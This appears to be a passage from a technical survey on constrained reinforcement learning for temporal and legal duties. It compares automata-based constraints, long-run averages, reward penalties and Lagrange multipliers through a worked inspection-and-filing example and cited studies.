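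It may be impossible to keep meeting the new deadline forever. In the working example, an attempt takes a day and succeeds with probability 0.8. Even an agent that tries every day will eventually fail three times in a row and breach the duty, after 155 days on average. The probability of never breaching is therefore zero under every policy. Without the deadline, the same agent complies with □◇*v* with probability 1. If some breaches are unavoidable, the designer can start a new three-day period after each one and limit the long-run average rate of breaches.

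### Automata for runs that never end

The automata described earlier record a breach by entering a "breached" state. A duty such as □◇*v* has no moment of breach, so it needs a different test, which a Büchi automaton provides. The designer marks some of the automaton's states as accepting, and the automaton accepts an endless run if the run visits at least one of them infinitely often.

An automaton with two states is enough for □◇*v*. It is in "inspected", the accepting state, after each day with a completed inspection, and in "waiting" after every other day. The designer joins it to the environment in the same way as for finite runs.

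Suppose the firm can do ordinary work, try to inspect, or dismiss its only licensed inspector. Dismissing her saves her salary but makes all later inspections impossible. The product MDP then has three reachable states:

| Environment | Memory | Ordinary work leads to | An attempt to inspect leads to | Dismissal leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector employed | Waiting | Employed, waiting | Employed, inspected (probability 0.8) or employed, waiting (0.2) | Gone, waiting |
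| Inspector employed | Inspected | Employed, waiting | Employed, inspected (0.8) or employed, waiting (0.2) | Gone, waiting |
| Inspector gone | Waiting | Gone, waiting | Not possible | Not possible |

The two states with the inspector employed form an end component, which is a set of states where the agent can remain forever and can always get from any state to any other. This component contains an accepting state, so an agent that stays in it can satisfy the duty. For example, an agent that tosses a coin each day to choose between work and an attempt to inspect would complete infinitely many inspections with probability 1. The state after dismissal is also an end component, but it has no accepting state. *Controller Synthesis for Omega-Regular and Steady-State Specifications* (Velasquez, Trivedi and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that the highest probability of satisfying a specification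 equals the highest probability of ending up in an accepting end component.

Once the firm dismisses its inspector, it is certain to violate the duty. An auditor with this model can therefore detect a breach that the inspection record alone could not prove.

A firm may have several recurrent duties, such as inspecting a boiler (*a*) and a fire alarm (*e*), written □◇*a* ∧ □◇*e*. *Reinforcement Learning with Soft Temporal Logic Constraints Using Limit-Deterministic Generalized Büchi Automaton* (Cai, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) uses an automaton with a separate set of accepting states for each duty. The method also records which sets the agent has not yet visited in the current round, so after inspecting the boiler, the agent can tell that only the alarm remains. With *n* duties, this record can take up to 2ⁿ − 1 values.

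Cai and colleagues also consider tasks that are impossible to complete, such as repeatedly visiting two regions when obstacles surround one of them. Every policy then satisfies the formula with probability zero, so an agent that maximizes this probability gains nothing by visiting even the accessible region. They penalize departures from the formula instead of forbidding them, so the agent can still do the part that is possible.

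### Complying with probability 1

Zeitler and colleagues (Reinforcement Learning Conference, 2024) study how to maximise discounted reward while satisfying such a duty with probability 1. Their results cover all ω-regular constraints, meaning those that finite automata can recognise on endless runs, including every formula of linear temporal logic. Since there may be no best policy, they look for a compliant one whose reward is within a chosen margin ε of the highest value that compliant policies can approach. They prove that, when the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find such a policy in polynomial time or report that no policy complies.

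The proof first removes every state from which the agent can no longer comply with probability 1, and every action that might lead to one. The agent then maximises reward for *k* steps using only the remaining states and actions, and afterwards switches to a policy that satisfies the duty. Because future rewards are discounted, the agent loses little reward by switching if *k* is large. If the reward per step is between 0 and *r*_max and the discount factor is γ, the loss is at most about *r*_max γ^*k* / (1 − γ).

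For the inspection duty, this means the agent must never dismiss the inspector but may leave her idle for a long time. With γ = 0.99 and daily rewards between 0 and 1, the agent can come within 1 unit of the best discounted total, which is at most 100, by ignoring inspections for about 460 days and then starting them. A smaller ε makes the delay longer. The theorem thus guarantees compliance with □◇*v* in a form that few regulators would accept. Zeitler and colleagues also prove that a memoryless policy with random choices can come equally close. Such a policy might inspect with a small probability each day, which sets no upper limit on the gaps between inspections.

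One method learns a policy without knowing the transition probabilities by adding a step counter to the state and giving the duty an artificial end. After a certain number of steps, each visit to a required state has a small probability of moving the agent to a success state. An agent that has not reached the success state by a final step receives a large penalty. An agent that keeps visiting the required states is therefore likely to reach the success state in time.

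In the hardest test, two simulated aircraft had to enter a region near a leader repeatedly without getting too close to each other or to the leader. A standard learning algorithm trained with this penalty succeeded in 100% of test episodes, compared with 0% when it was trained only to avoid collisions. Constrained policy optimisation, which treats a violation as a CMDP cost, succeeded in 12%, although it trained for about 2 million steps instead of 8 million. Because the test episodes were finite, these results can't show that the aircraft would keep returning forever.

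### The long-run average cost

Büchi acceptance ignores frequency. As Velasquez and colleagues observe, a policy that reaches an accepting transition every ten steps is as good as one that does so at every step. A long-run average measures frequency directly. For a policy π and cost *c*, it is

J_c(π) = lim_{T→∞} (1/T) E[ *c*(s₁,a₁) + … + *c*(s_T,a_T) ]

The constraint is J_c(π) ≤ *d*. If each breach has a cost of 1, *d* is the permitted average number of breaches per step, so a designer doesn't need to choose a discount factor or an end date.

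Averaging has a serious weakness for legal duties, because requiring an average cost of zero does not rule out breaches. Suppose an agent breaches its duty on each of the first 1,000 steps and then complies forever. Its average cost is 1 after 1,000 steps, 0.1 after 10,000 and 0.001 after a million, and it converges to exactly zero. The same is true for any finite number of early breaches. Even infinitely many breaches can average zero if they become rare enough. An agent that breaches at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has only 20 breaches in the first million steps, and the proportion keeps falling. Discounting has a different weakness, which is that it gives little weight to late breaches.

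The average is more useful when breaches are unavoidable and recur, as with the three-day inspection deadline. Suppose each day of ordinary work is worth 1, and a new three-day period starts after each inspection or breach. The table shows the results of starting inspection attempts at different points and continuing until one succeeds or the period ends.

| When attempts start in each period | Share of days left for ordinary work | Breaches per day | Breaches per year |
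|---|---|---|---|
| Three days left | 0% | 0.0065 | 2.4 |
| Two days left | 45% | 0.018 | 6.6 |
| One day left | 67% | 0.067 | 24 |
| Never | 100% | 0.33 | 122 |

With a limit of 0.01 breaches per day, the best policy tries with probability 0.80 when three days remain, and on every later day until it succeeds. This leaves about 14% of days for ordinary work. A linear program can find this policy. The program's variables are the long-run shares of days on which the agent is in each state and takes each action. These shares must add to 1, and the agent must enter each state as often as it leaves it. The reward and the number of breaches are weighted sums of the shares.

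Velasquez and colleagues combine such frequency limits with automata. A designer could require a firm to carry out infinitely many inspections and to spend at least 10% of its days on them. This prevents inspections from becoming ever rarer, but it doesn't limit the gap between them, so the firm could inspect on 100 days in a row and then make no inspections for 900.

### Recurrence as both objective and constraint

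Sometimes the agent's own goal is also recurrent. In *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025), the agent maximises the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, but must also visit another set infinitely often with probability at least *q*.

Suppose the firm wants to make a profit again and again but can do so only if it stops paying the inspector's salary, and the inspection duty must hold in at least 90% of runs. Under the best policy, the firm dismisses her in 10% of runs. A memoryless policy cannot achieve this, because even a 0.1% chance of dismissing her each day means she is eventually dismissed with probability 1. The agent has to choose at random, once, at the start, between a policy that always keeps her and one that dismisses her. Wagner and colleagues prove that if any policy meets the constraint,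 some best policy makes one such choice between two memoryless policies, which may themselves need to randomise.

If the salary did not prevent profits, the firm could have both. A deterministic memoryless policy would still fail in a simple model where the agent must choose between profitable work and inspection from the same state, because it would always make the same choice. One bit of memory, recording which goal the agent reached last, lets it alternate.

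To find the best policy, Wagner and colleagues merge each largest possible end component into a single state. From there the agent either leaves by one of the available exits or commits to staying forever. With known probabilities, the merged problem is a linear program. Its variables are the probability of staying forever in each component and the expected number of times the agent takes each exit. In the example, writing *y* for these quantities, the program is:

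maximise *y*_dismiss subject to *y*_keep + *y*_dismiss = 1, *y*_keep ≥ 0.9, and *y*_dismiss ≥ 0

The solution is *y*_keep = 0.9 and *y*_dismiss = 0.1.

The same merger turns the problem into one about long-run averages. When the agent commits to a component, it moves to a final state that gives a reward of 1 per step for each goal the component can satisfy. Each run then has an average of 1 or 0 for each goal, and the expected average is the probability of satisfying that goal. Giving a reward of 1 for each inspection instead would not work, because an agent that inspected every tenth day would average 0.1 and one that inspected on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on would average 0, although both satisfy □◇*v*.

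Wagner and colleagues treat only one constraint and leave multiple constraints and the full range of ω-regular specifications to later work, so a firm with many recurrent duties could not use their results directly.

### What an agent can learn from finite experience

The linear programs above need the transition probabilities, which a learner has to estimate. The 2026 method of Yu and colleagues, which keeps a running total of the violation in the state, lets an agent learn under a long-run average constraint while it is already acting. Write *g* for the limit minus the cost, so that the average of *g* must be at least zero. The running total is a debt *z*, which increases when *g* is negative and decreases when it is positive. The agent maximises the modified reward

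*r*(*s*,*a*) + Φ(*z*) − Φ(*z*′)

where *z*′ is the debt after the step. The function Φ is zero when there is no debt, grows with the square of a small debt, and grows in a straight line for a large one. The penalty for a further violation therefore rises with the debt only up to a maximum. When the agent adds up its modified rewards, the intermediate values of Φ cancel, leaving the original total reward minus Φ of the final debt.

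Yu and colleagues measure the total violation and the regret, which is the reward lost compared with the best policy that uses only the current state. With high probability, both grow no faster than √*T* over *T* steps, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the problem. The bound on the average violation per step therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√*T*, so a hundred times more experience reduces it by a factor of ten. But doing better than the limit requires subtracts from the total, so earlier good conduct can offset a later breach.

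In a test on a small chain of states over 32,000 steps, both quantities grew more slowly than *T*, while the violations of two earlier methods grew in proportion to *T*. The total computation grows as *T*^2.5, so doubling the length of a run multiplies the computation by almost six. The method also requires the designer to know by what margin some policy can meet the constraint.

The guarantee assumes a "weakly communicating" environment, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other, apart from states that it eventually leaves for good under every policy. The inspection example violates this assumption because dismissal is irreversible, and so does a model in which a disclosed secret can never become secret again. Some such assumption is necessary. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm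 can guarantee a near-optimal policy for long-run average rewards after a bounded number of samples. This is because such rewards can encode a safety duty, for example by giving 1 per step until a breach and 0 afterwards.

Yang and colleagues require such a guarantee to bound the number of samples by a polynomial in the number of states and actions, the accuracy and the permitted chance of failure. They prove that a formula allows this for every environment if and only if it is finitary. The duties □¬*b*, ◇*v* and □◇*v* are not finitary, and neither is the recurring three-day deadline, although a finite record can prove its breach.

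The proof uses two environments that look identical until a rare event occurs. In each, one action leads to a goal with probability *p* per attempt and the other leads to a trap with the same probability. Otherwise nothing happens. The two environments differ only in which action is which. Repeating the right action reaches the goal with probability 1, and repeating the wrong one reaches the trap with probability 1. Until the agent has seen one of these events, it can only guess. To be wrong with probability at most δ, it needs at least

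log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 160 when *p* = 0.01 and about 1.6 million when *p* is one in a million. Since the agent does not know *p*, no fixed number of samples is enough.

An end date removes the problem because very rare events then matter little. If an action taken daily has a one-in-a-million chance of disclosing a secret each time, an agent that repeats it forever will eventually disclose the secret, but the chance over five years is only about 0.2%. A learner that misses such a small risk can still have a near-optimal policy for a five-year duty, but not for a permanent one.

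If the duty must remain permanent, the designer can supply more information about the environment. Wagner and colleagues assume a known lower bound *p* on the nonzero probabilities of moves within end components, and a known upper bound *B* on the average time before the agent settles into its lasting behaviour. They also assume a simulator that can sample any action in any state. Their algorithm then finds a policy within ε of the best one and within ε of meeting the constraint. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it uses 1/*p* + *B*/ε² samples for each state and action. They prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

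The term 1/*p* arises because the learner has to discover which moves are possible. Suppose the firm dismisses its inspector and then tries to rehire her. If the probability of success is zero, the firm can no longer fulfil its duty. If it is one in a million per attempt, the firm can keep trying until she returns and still inspect infinitely often with probability 1. A learner that has never seen a successful rehiring cannot distinguish these cases without a lower bound on *p*.

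If the bounds are unknown, Wagner and colleagues repeat the algorithm with more samples, a larger assumed *B* and a smaller ε each time. If some policy meets the constraint, both the shortfall in the objective and the constraint violation converge to zero with probability 1. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* had left open whether a convergent algorithm exists for all of linear temporal logic, and this result settles the question only for recurrence with a simulator. The designer also cannot tell from the procedure when the current policy is good enough to use.

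## Where per-step penalties fail and where they suffice

Many designers subtract a penalty from the reward instead of using constraints, because this leaves an ordinary MDP that standard software can handle. Critics object that such penalties ignore history, punish lawful delay, cannot produce some of the best policies and need a lot of tuning. Only some of these objections still apply once the state records the status of the duty.

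### A penalty without memory

Suppose the designer subtracts *w* for every day on which no filing succeeds, and the agent observes the value of the day's work but not whether it has already filed. One day's choice then has no effect on later days, so the agent treats each day separately. If it attempts to file, it gives up the day's work and avoids the penalty with probability 0.8. Filing is the better choice when 0.8*w* exceeds the value of the work, which happens when *w* is above 1.25 on days 2 and 3 and above 3.75 on day 1.

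With *w* between these values, the agent tries on both day 2 and day 3, even if it succeeds on day 2. It breaches the duty in 4% of runs and loses 2 units of work. An agent that starts on day 2 and stops after a success has the same breach rate but loses only 1.2 units on average. With *w* above 3.75, the agent tries every day, which reduces the breach rate to 0.8% but loses all 5 units. Starting on day 1 and stopping after a success gives the same 0.8% rate and loses 3.24 units on average.

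Adding one bit to the state to record whether the firm has filed removes this waste. A per-step penalty can depend on the past if the state records it, so the designer can fix the problem without giving up penalties.

### A charge for each unfiled day

With that bit in the state, the designer can impose a penalty of *w* for each day that ends with the report unfiled, up to the deadline. To find what the agent will do, we work backwards from day 3, adding up lost work and expected penalties.

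- Day 3: an attempt costs 1 + 0.2*w* and ordinary work costs *w*, so the agent tries if *w* > 1.25.
- Day 2, if *w* > 1.25: an attempt costs 1 + 0.2(*w* + 1 + 0.2*w*) = 1.2 + 0.24*w*, and waiting costs *w* + 1 + 0.2*w* = 1 + 1.2*w*. The attempt is always cheaper in this range.
- Day 1, if *w* > 1.25: an attempt costs 3 + 0.2(*w* + 1.2 + 0.24*w*) = 3.24 + 0.248*w*, and waiting costs *w* + 1.2 + 0.24*w* = 1.2 + 1.24*w*. The attempt is cheaper if *w* > 2.04 / 0.992, or about 2.06.

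So the agent starts on day 2 and retries after a failure only if *w* is between 1.25 and about 2.06. If *w* is between 0.625 and 1.25, the agent tries once on day 2 and gives up if the attempt fails, because a success on day 3 would save only one day's charge instead of two. It therefore breaches the duty in 20% of runs.

The range is narrow because the charge also applies to lawful delay. Starting on day 1 instead of day 2 reduces the expected number of unfiled days by 0.992. Of this, 0.96 comes from days 1 and 2, when the firm is still allowed to wait. About 97% of the pressure to start early therefore comes from charging for lawful delay. To apply the charge only when time runs out, the designer needs to know the day as well as whether the firm has filed.

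A daily penalty is appropriate where the law imposes a daily charge, such as interest on an overdue payment. The penalty then represents a real consequence of being late, provided it starts after the deadline.

### A fine at the deadline

A fine *F* applies once, if day 3 ends without a successful filing. The same backward calculation gives:

- Day 3: an attempt costs 1 + 0.2*F* and ordinary work costs *F*, so the agent tries if *F* > 1.25.
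- Day 2, if *F* > 1.25: an attempt costs 1 + 0.2(1 + 0.2*F*) = 1.2 + 0.04*F*, and waiting costs 1 + 0.2*F*. The attempt is again cheaper if *F* > 1.25.
- Day 1, if *F* > 1.25: an attempt costs 3 + 0.2(1.2 + 0.04*F*) = 3.24 + 0.008*F*, and waiting costs 1.2 + 0.04*F*. The attempt is cheaper if *F* > 2.04 / 0.032 = 63.75.

Below 1.25, the agent never files. The table compares the penalties with the 2% constraint, leaving out sizes at which the agent never files.

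| Method | Size of penalty | What the agent does | Expected work lost | Probability of breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty without memory | 1.25 to 3.75 | Tries on days 2 and 3, even after filing | 2 | 4% |
| Penalty without memory | Above 3.75 | Tries every day, even after filing | 5 | 0.8% |
| Charge per unfiled day | 0.625 to 1.25 | Tries once, on day 2 | 1 | 20% |
| Charge per unfiled day | 1.25 to 2.06 | Starts on day 2 | 1.2 | 4% |
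| Charge per unfiled day | Above 2.06 | Starts on day 1 | 3.24 | 0.8% |
| Fine at the deadline | 1.25 to 63.75 | Starts on day 2 | 1.2 | 4% |
| Fine at the deadline | Above 63.75 | Starts on day 1 | 3.24 | 0.8% |
| Constraint with a 2% limit | None | Tries on day 1 with probability 0.625, then every day until it succeeds | 2.475 | 2% |

The fine doesn't have to be set nearly as precisely as the daily charge. A designer who wants the agent to start on day 2 gets the same result with a fine of 5 or 50.

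### Why no fine produces the 2% policy

The best policy under the 2% limit is not in any of the rows for fines. Any fine above 1.25 and below 63.75 makes the agent wait on day 1, and any fine above 63.75 makes it try. At exactly 63.75, lost work and expected fines total 3.75 for both plans and for every random choice between them, including the 2% policy (2.475 + 0.02 × 63.75 = 3.75). A learner facing this fine therefore has no reason to choose the 2% policy over the plan that breaches twice as often.

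The correct Lagrange multiplier for this problem is 63.75, so even knowing the multiplier is not enough to find the right policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, every strategy gives Alice the same expected winnings. Most of those strategies are still poor, because Bob could exploit them if he could change his own. Likewise, the agent has to find the one policy, among those that tie, that would still do well if the multiplier could change.

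In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) study a wider class of problems, including constrained MDPs, in which the goal is a convex function of how often the agent takes each action in each state. They show that these problems cannot in general be formulated with a stationary reward, which is a fixed function of the state and action.

If the firm may not randomise, whether a fine is enough depends on which plans are available. With the original plans, the best one within the limit is to start on day 1, and any fine above 63.75 produces it. Suppose the firm can also hand the whole matter to an agency on day 1, for a fee worth 2.6 units of work, and the agency misses the deadline in 1.9% of cases. Hiring the agency is then the best plan that meets the limit without randomising. But the firm does better by starting on day 2 for any fine between 1.25 and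 about 66.7, and by starting on day 1 for any fine above about 58.2. These ranges overlap, so no fine leads the firm to hire the agency.

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) illustrates the same failure with a problem that doesn't involve time. The task is to minimise cos(*x*) for *x* between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin(*x*) at or below a limit ε. The solution is the *x* at which sin(*x*) = ε. If the designer instead minimises cos(*x*) + *c* sin(*x*), every *c* below 1 gives *x* = π/2, which ignores the limit, and every *c* above 1 gives *x* = 0, which is much stricter than necessary. In general, fixed weights can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the curve, so they miss any that lie in a dent, including the agency's.

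A firm can fill the dents in the trade-off curve between reward and compliance by randomising between the plans on either side. A constrained MDP that allows random policies therefore has a correct multiplier under the usual conditions, but policies that break the constraint can still tie with policies that meet it.

### Carrying the multiplier in the state

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which ties make every fixed weighting useless. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂, and from either of those it may stay or return to R₀. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise should spend as much time as possible in R₀. The agent is like an inspector who has to cover two factories but prefers the head office.

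The best policy tosses a fair coin at every step and spends a third of its time in each place. Suppose a designer tries to produce this policy with a single reward function that gives 1 for each step in R₀, λ₁ for each step in R₁ and λ₂ for each step in R₂.

- If both weights are below 1, the agent is in R₀ every second step. That leaves half of its time for R₁ and R₂, which need two thirds between them.
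- If the larger weight is above 1, the agent goes to that place and stays there forever.
- If both weights equal 1, every step earns 1 wherever the agent is, so every policy is optimal.

The third case does include the best policy, but the reward provides no information about how to find it.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues respond by adding the multipliers to the state. During training, the agent practises with many different values of λ₁ and λ₂ and learns the best response to each. During use, the multipliers keep changing. After each block of T₀ steps, the program applies the usual update to each of them:

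λᵢ ← max( 0, λᵢ − η × ( average of *r*ᵢ over the block − *c*ᵢ ) )

where *r*ᵢ is 1 when the agent is in Rᵢ and 0 otherwise, *c*ᵢ is the required share of time, and η is a step size. In their run, η is 0.5 and a block has ten steps. Each block spent entirely away from R₁ raises λ₁ by about 0.17, and each block spent entirely in R₁ lowers it by about 0.33. When λ₁ rises above 1 and above λ₂, the agent moves to R₁ and stays until the multiplier has fallen. None of the policies it uses along the way meets the requirements, but the average share of time in R₁ comes out at one third.

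The multiplier thus keeps a running record of how far the agent has fallen behind. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability 1 if some policy can meet them all with a margin and each block gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B is the largest possible gap between *r*ᵢ and *c*ᵢ in a single step. With η = 0.5 and B = 2/3, the shortfall could be as large as 0.11 when the best possible average is 0.33, so this bound is loose unless η is small.

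In a larger version of the test, an agent moving on a plane had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) extends the approach to many agents. Its experiments use a fixed step size, so the multiplier stays close to its best value without settling on it.

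A firm with many incidents could use this method for its reports, with the multiplier serving as the fine. With a limit of 2% and a step size of 10, each breach raises the multiplier by 9.8 and each report on time lowers it by 0.2, so 49 reports on time cancel one breach. The agent starts on day 2 when the multiplier is below 63.75 and on day 1 when it is above. Over many incidents, it starts on day 1 in about 62.5% of cases. This produces the 2% breach rate, which no fixed fine could do.

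The firm does not choose at random how to handle an incident, which may be easier to explain to a regulator. But it has to admit that it became less careful because of a good record. The multiplier's starting value also matters. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues start with multipliers of zero, and an agent that did so here would ignore the first report. It would then start on day 2, with a 4% risk of breach, for about 270 incidents on average before the multiplier reached 63.75. The theorem still holds because early breaches do not affect a long-run average. A designer can avoid the problem by starting with a high multiplier.

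### Rewarding compliance

An agent rewarded for every compliant step can earn more by prolonging the run. Neufeld and colleagues calculate the effect in a small version of their merchant game. The merchant starts in a dangerous area, and its route to the market passes a rock and a tree. Extracting ore or wood earns 50 points, and each item unloaded at the market earns 100. A rule forbids extracting wood. The merchant also earns a reward *r* for every step when it is not breaking the rule.

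Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

| Policy | Total discounted reward |
|---|---|
| Obey: take only the ore to the market | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) |
| Disobey: take both ore and wood | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + *r*(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − *r*γ⁴ |
| Stall: stay in the dangerous area until the run ends | *r*(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵ |

The disobedient merchant gains 50 points at step 4 and 100 at step 10, and gives up *r* once, at step 4. Obeying is better only if *r* > 50 + 100γ⁶. The stalling merchant makes 15 failed attempts to escape, then loses 50 points for the damage it has suffered. It earns nothing from trade but collects *r* for five more steps than the others. Obeying is better than stalling only if

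*r* < (50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵) / (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴)

With γ = 0.9, *r* would have to be above 103.1 to deter the breach and below 60.0 to prevent stalling, so no value of *r* works. If the discount factor γ is lowered to 0.8, any *r* between about 76.2 and 123.3 makes obeying the best of the three options. But as Neufeld and colleagues point out, the designer may already have tuned γ for the merchant's main task.

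A penalty at the breach helps here, but more memory does not, because the state in this method already includes the automaton for the rule. With γ = 0.9, a penalty above 103.1 for extracting wood makes obeying better than disobeying. Obeying is then worth about 75.4 and stalling about −10.3, however large the penalty is. Neufeld and colleagues call this approach normative restraining bolts, which the section on breach describes.

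A single bonus for fulfilling a duty is safer than a reward at every step. In the working example, a bonus of 10 for filing on time has the same effect as a fine of 10 for failing to file on time, because every run contains one incident. The two would differ if the agent could affect the number of incidents, since a bonus might then make it worthwhile to cause one.

### When a penalty matches a risk limit

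Jiang and colleagues report results that support using penalties. They add the cost accumulated so far to the state and penalise every run whose total cost exceeds a limit *c*_max. In the basic version, the penalty is λ times the run's total cost. They scale it up at later steps to cancel discounting.

They then calculate how large λ must be. Let Ψ* be the highest expected reward without any constraint, and let Ψ_safe be the highest that a policy can earn while staying within the limit in every run. The best policy under the penalty earns at most Ψ* before penalties. It must also do at least as well as the best fully compliant policy, which earns Ψ_safe and pays nothing. Its expected penalties are therefore at most Ψ* − Ψ_safe. Each run that exceeds the limit costs at least λ*c*_max, so the probability of exceeding the limit is at most α whenever

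λ ≥ (Ψ* − Ψ_safe) / (α *c*_max)

They derive a similar bound for a limit on expected total cost. An infinite λ gives the every-run compliance described earlier.

These results guarantee compliance, but the policy may be too cautious. Jiang and colleagues also prove that if every run that exceeds the limit incurs the same total penalty, the best policy under the penalty is also the best policy under a chance constraint at some risk level. If the penalty is instead proportional to the excess, the best policy is also the best one under some limit on the expected excess.

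The penalty determines that risk level, so the designer does not choose it. In the working example, a fine of 10 leads to the best policy for a limit of 4%, and a fine of 100 to the best policy for a limit of 0.8%, but no fine corresponds to a limit of 2%. Therefore, although every fine matches some limit, many limits have no matching fine. This is why the theorems of Jiang and colleagues and the counterexample of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues can both be correct.

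The formula for λ assumes that some policy complies in every run, which is impossible in the working example. We can repeat the argument with the day-1 start as the comparison. It loses 3.24 units and breaches in 0.8% of runs, so a fine of at least 3.24 / (0.02 − 0.008) = 270 guarantees a breach probability of at most 2%. This is more than four times the fine needed, but the excess does no harm here because every fine above 63.75 produces the same plan.

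Penalties work best when the agent can avoid breaches completely. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, in this case, any penalty above some finite threshold gives policies that are safe and optimal for the constrained problem. The proof assumes that failure happens within a bounded time once it becomes unavoidable, so discounting cannot make the penalty negligible. If every attempt to file succeeded, for example, filing on day 2 or day 3 would take 1 unit of work and always avoid a breach, so the designer would only need to set the fine above 1 to make filing optimal.

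A daily charge would still be a poor substitute. If filing were certain to succeed, a charge above 2 per unfiled day would make the firm file on day 1 and lose 3 units for no legal benefit.

### Tuning and accountability

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that a designer has to tune only one number, raising it if the policy breaks the limit and lowering it if the policy is too cautious. Their algorithm automates part of this by multiplying λ by 0.95, down to a fixed minimum, when no recent episode has exceeded the limit.

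Ramirez and colleagues reply that each trial can require a full training run. In one example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a systematic search needed seven runs to find a suitable penalty. In another, a classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, and none came within one percentage point of the target. The closest weight that met the requirement gave 74% accuracy. A Lagrangian method reached the target with 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid, with 84% accuracy. Neither example involves reinforcement learning, and Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a good weight.

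Multiplier methods also need tuning. They can oscillate, as described in the first section, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a multiplier that reacts too slowly allows violations, while one that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a technique from control engineering to reduce the oscillation, but tests it only in simulation. In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the multiplier adjusts during use, but its upper bound comes from a sweep of eight fixed values between 0.3 and 1,000 in each environment.

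Memory can matter more than whether the penalty weight adapts. One test in *Sauté RL* used a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. The table shows the safety cost during training.

| Method | Mean cost | Cost exceeded in only 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures | 19.9 | 68 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 16.7 | 64 |
| Lagrange multiplier with damping | 13.7 | 83 |
| Large penalty, with the remaining budget in the state | 0.2 | 0 |

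All four methods reached the goals about equally well. The comparison covers one task, and Sootla and colleagues were testing their own method, but they report that considerable tuning of the damped multiplier made no significant difference.

Memory does not answer the objection about accountability. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a constraint specifies the level a system must meet, so anyone can check it, and relaxing it is a visible change. Relaxing a penalty can pass for routine tuning. In the working example, lowering the fine from 70 to 60 raises the probability of breach from 0.8% to 4%, which no one could tell from the fines alone. A firm could publish its measured breach rate alongside its fines, but it would still have no stated limit to compare that rate with.

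Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences and quantities without a clear threshold. They note that a constraint met on training data may fail on new data, a weakness that penalties share. Legal duties usually have a threshold, which favours constraints, but a large penalty is a reasonable shortcut when the aim is simply to make breaches as rare as possible.

### A test with investment rules

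*Internalizing Investment Mandates* (Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues, for a November 2026 conference on AI in finance) compares a reward penalty with another way of teaching rules. Each day, the agent divides a portfolio among five share funds, three bond funds and two commodity funds. It must follow six rules: a cap on concentration, a minimum and a maximum each for shares and bonds, and a minimum for commodities.

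The thresholds depend on whether a statistical model classifies the market as "bull", "bear" or "crisis". Shares must make up at least 40% of the portfolio in a bull market and at most 30% in a crisis, so no fixed portfolio can always comply. Yıldız and colleagues trained the agents on data from 2005 to 2020 and tested them on 2021 to May 2026, with five training runs for each method.

The reward penalty subtracts an amount from the day's return for a violation. The new method leaves the reward unchanged and adds a term to the training objective instead. At each training step, it draws eight possible portfolios from the current policy and scores them with a smooth version of the rules. The added term pushes the policy towards higher scores, so the agent can learn directly which way to move the portfolio instead of inferring it from changes in reward.

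| Method | Days with a violation | Total return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained, without the market label | 96.2% | 115.7% | 0.76 |
| Unconstrained, with the market label | 97.9% | 92.2% | 0.69 |
| Reward penalty | 33.4% | 58.7% | 0.74 |
| New method | 4.8% | 39.8% | 0.60 |
| Equal weights at all times | 7.2% | 69.5% | 0.88 |
| Equal weights, adjusted to the current rules | 0% | 58.1% | 0.80 |

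The Sharpe ratio is return divided by its volatility, so higher is better. Yıldız and colleagues attribute the penalty's 33.4% to shares' strong performance during the test period, which often made it more profitable to hold too many shares and accept the penalty.

The comparison does not show that penalties must fail. The new term has a fixed weight, so it is also a penalty, applied to the policy's training objective instead of the reward. Yıldız and colleagues report results for six values of that weight, and violations fell from 22.9% at the lowest weight to 4.8% at the highest. They report results for only one value of the reward penalty, and a larger one might have done better. They also did not train an agent with a Lagrange multiplier.

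The simplest method in the table that adapts to the rules starts from equal weights and adjusts the portfolio to fit the limits for the current market. It had the best compliance, with no violations, and a better Sharpe ratio than either agent trained to follow the rules. When a program can check and correct an action before carrying it out, a designer may not need to teach the agent the rule at all. Yıldız and colleagues consider such a check essential in real use and present their method as a way to reduce how often it has to correct an action.

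Each day's compliance depends only on that day's portfolio and market label, so the duties are punctual and a per-step penalty can describe them exactly. The study therefore shows that a penalty can be too weak even when no memory is needed, but it does not test duties that extend over time. To test those, the mandate would need a rule such as a ten-day deadline for correcting a portfolio that has drifted outside its limits.

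## Planning ahead to meet a duty

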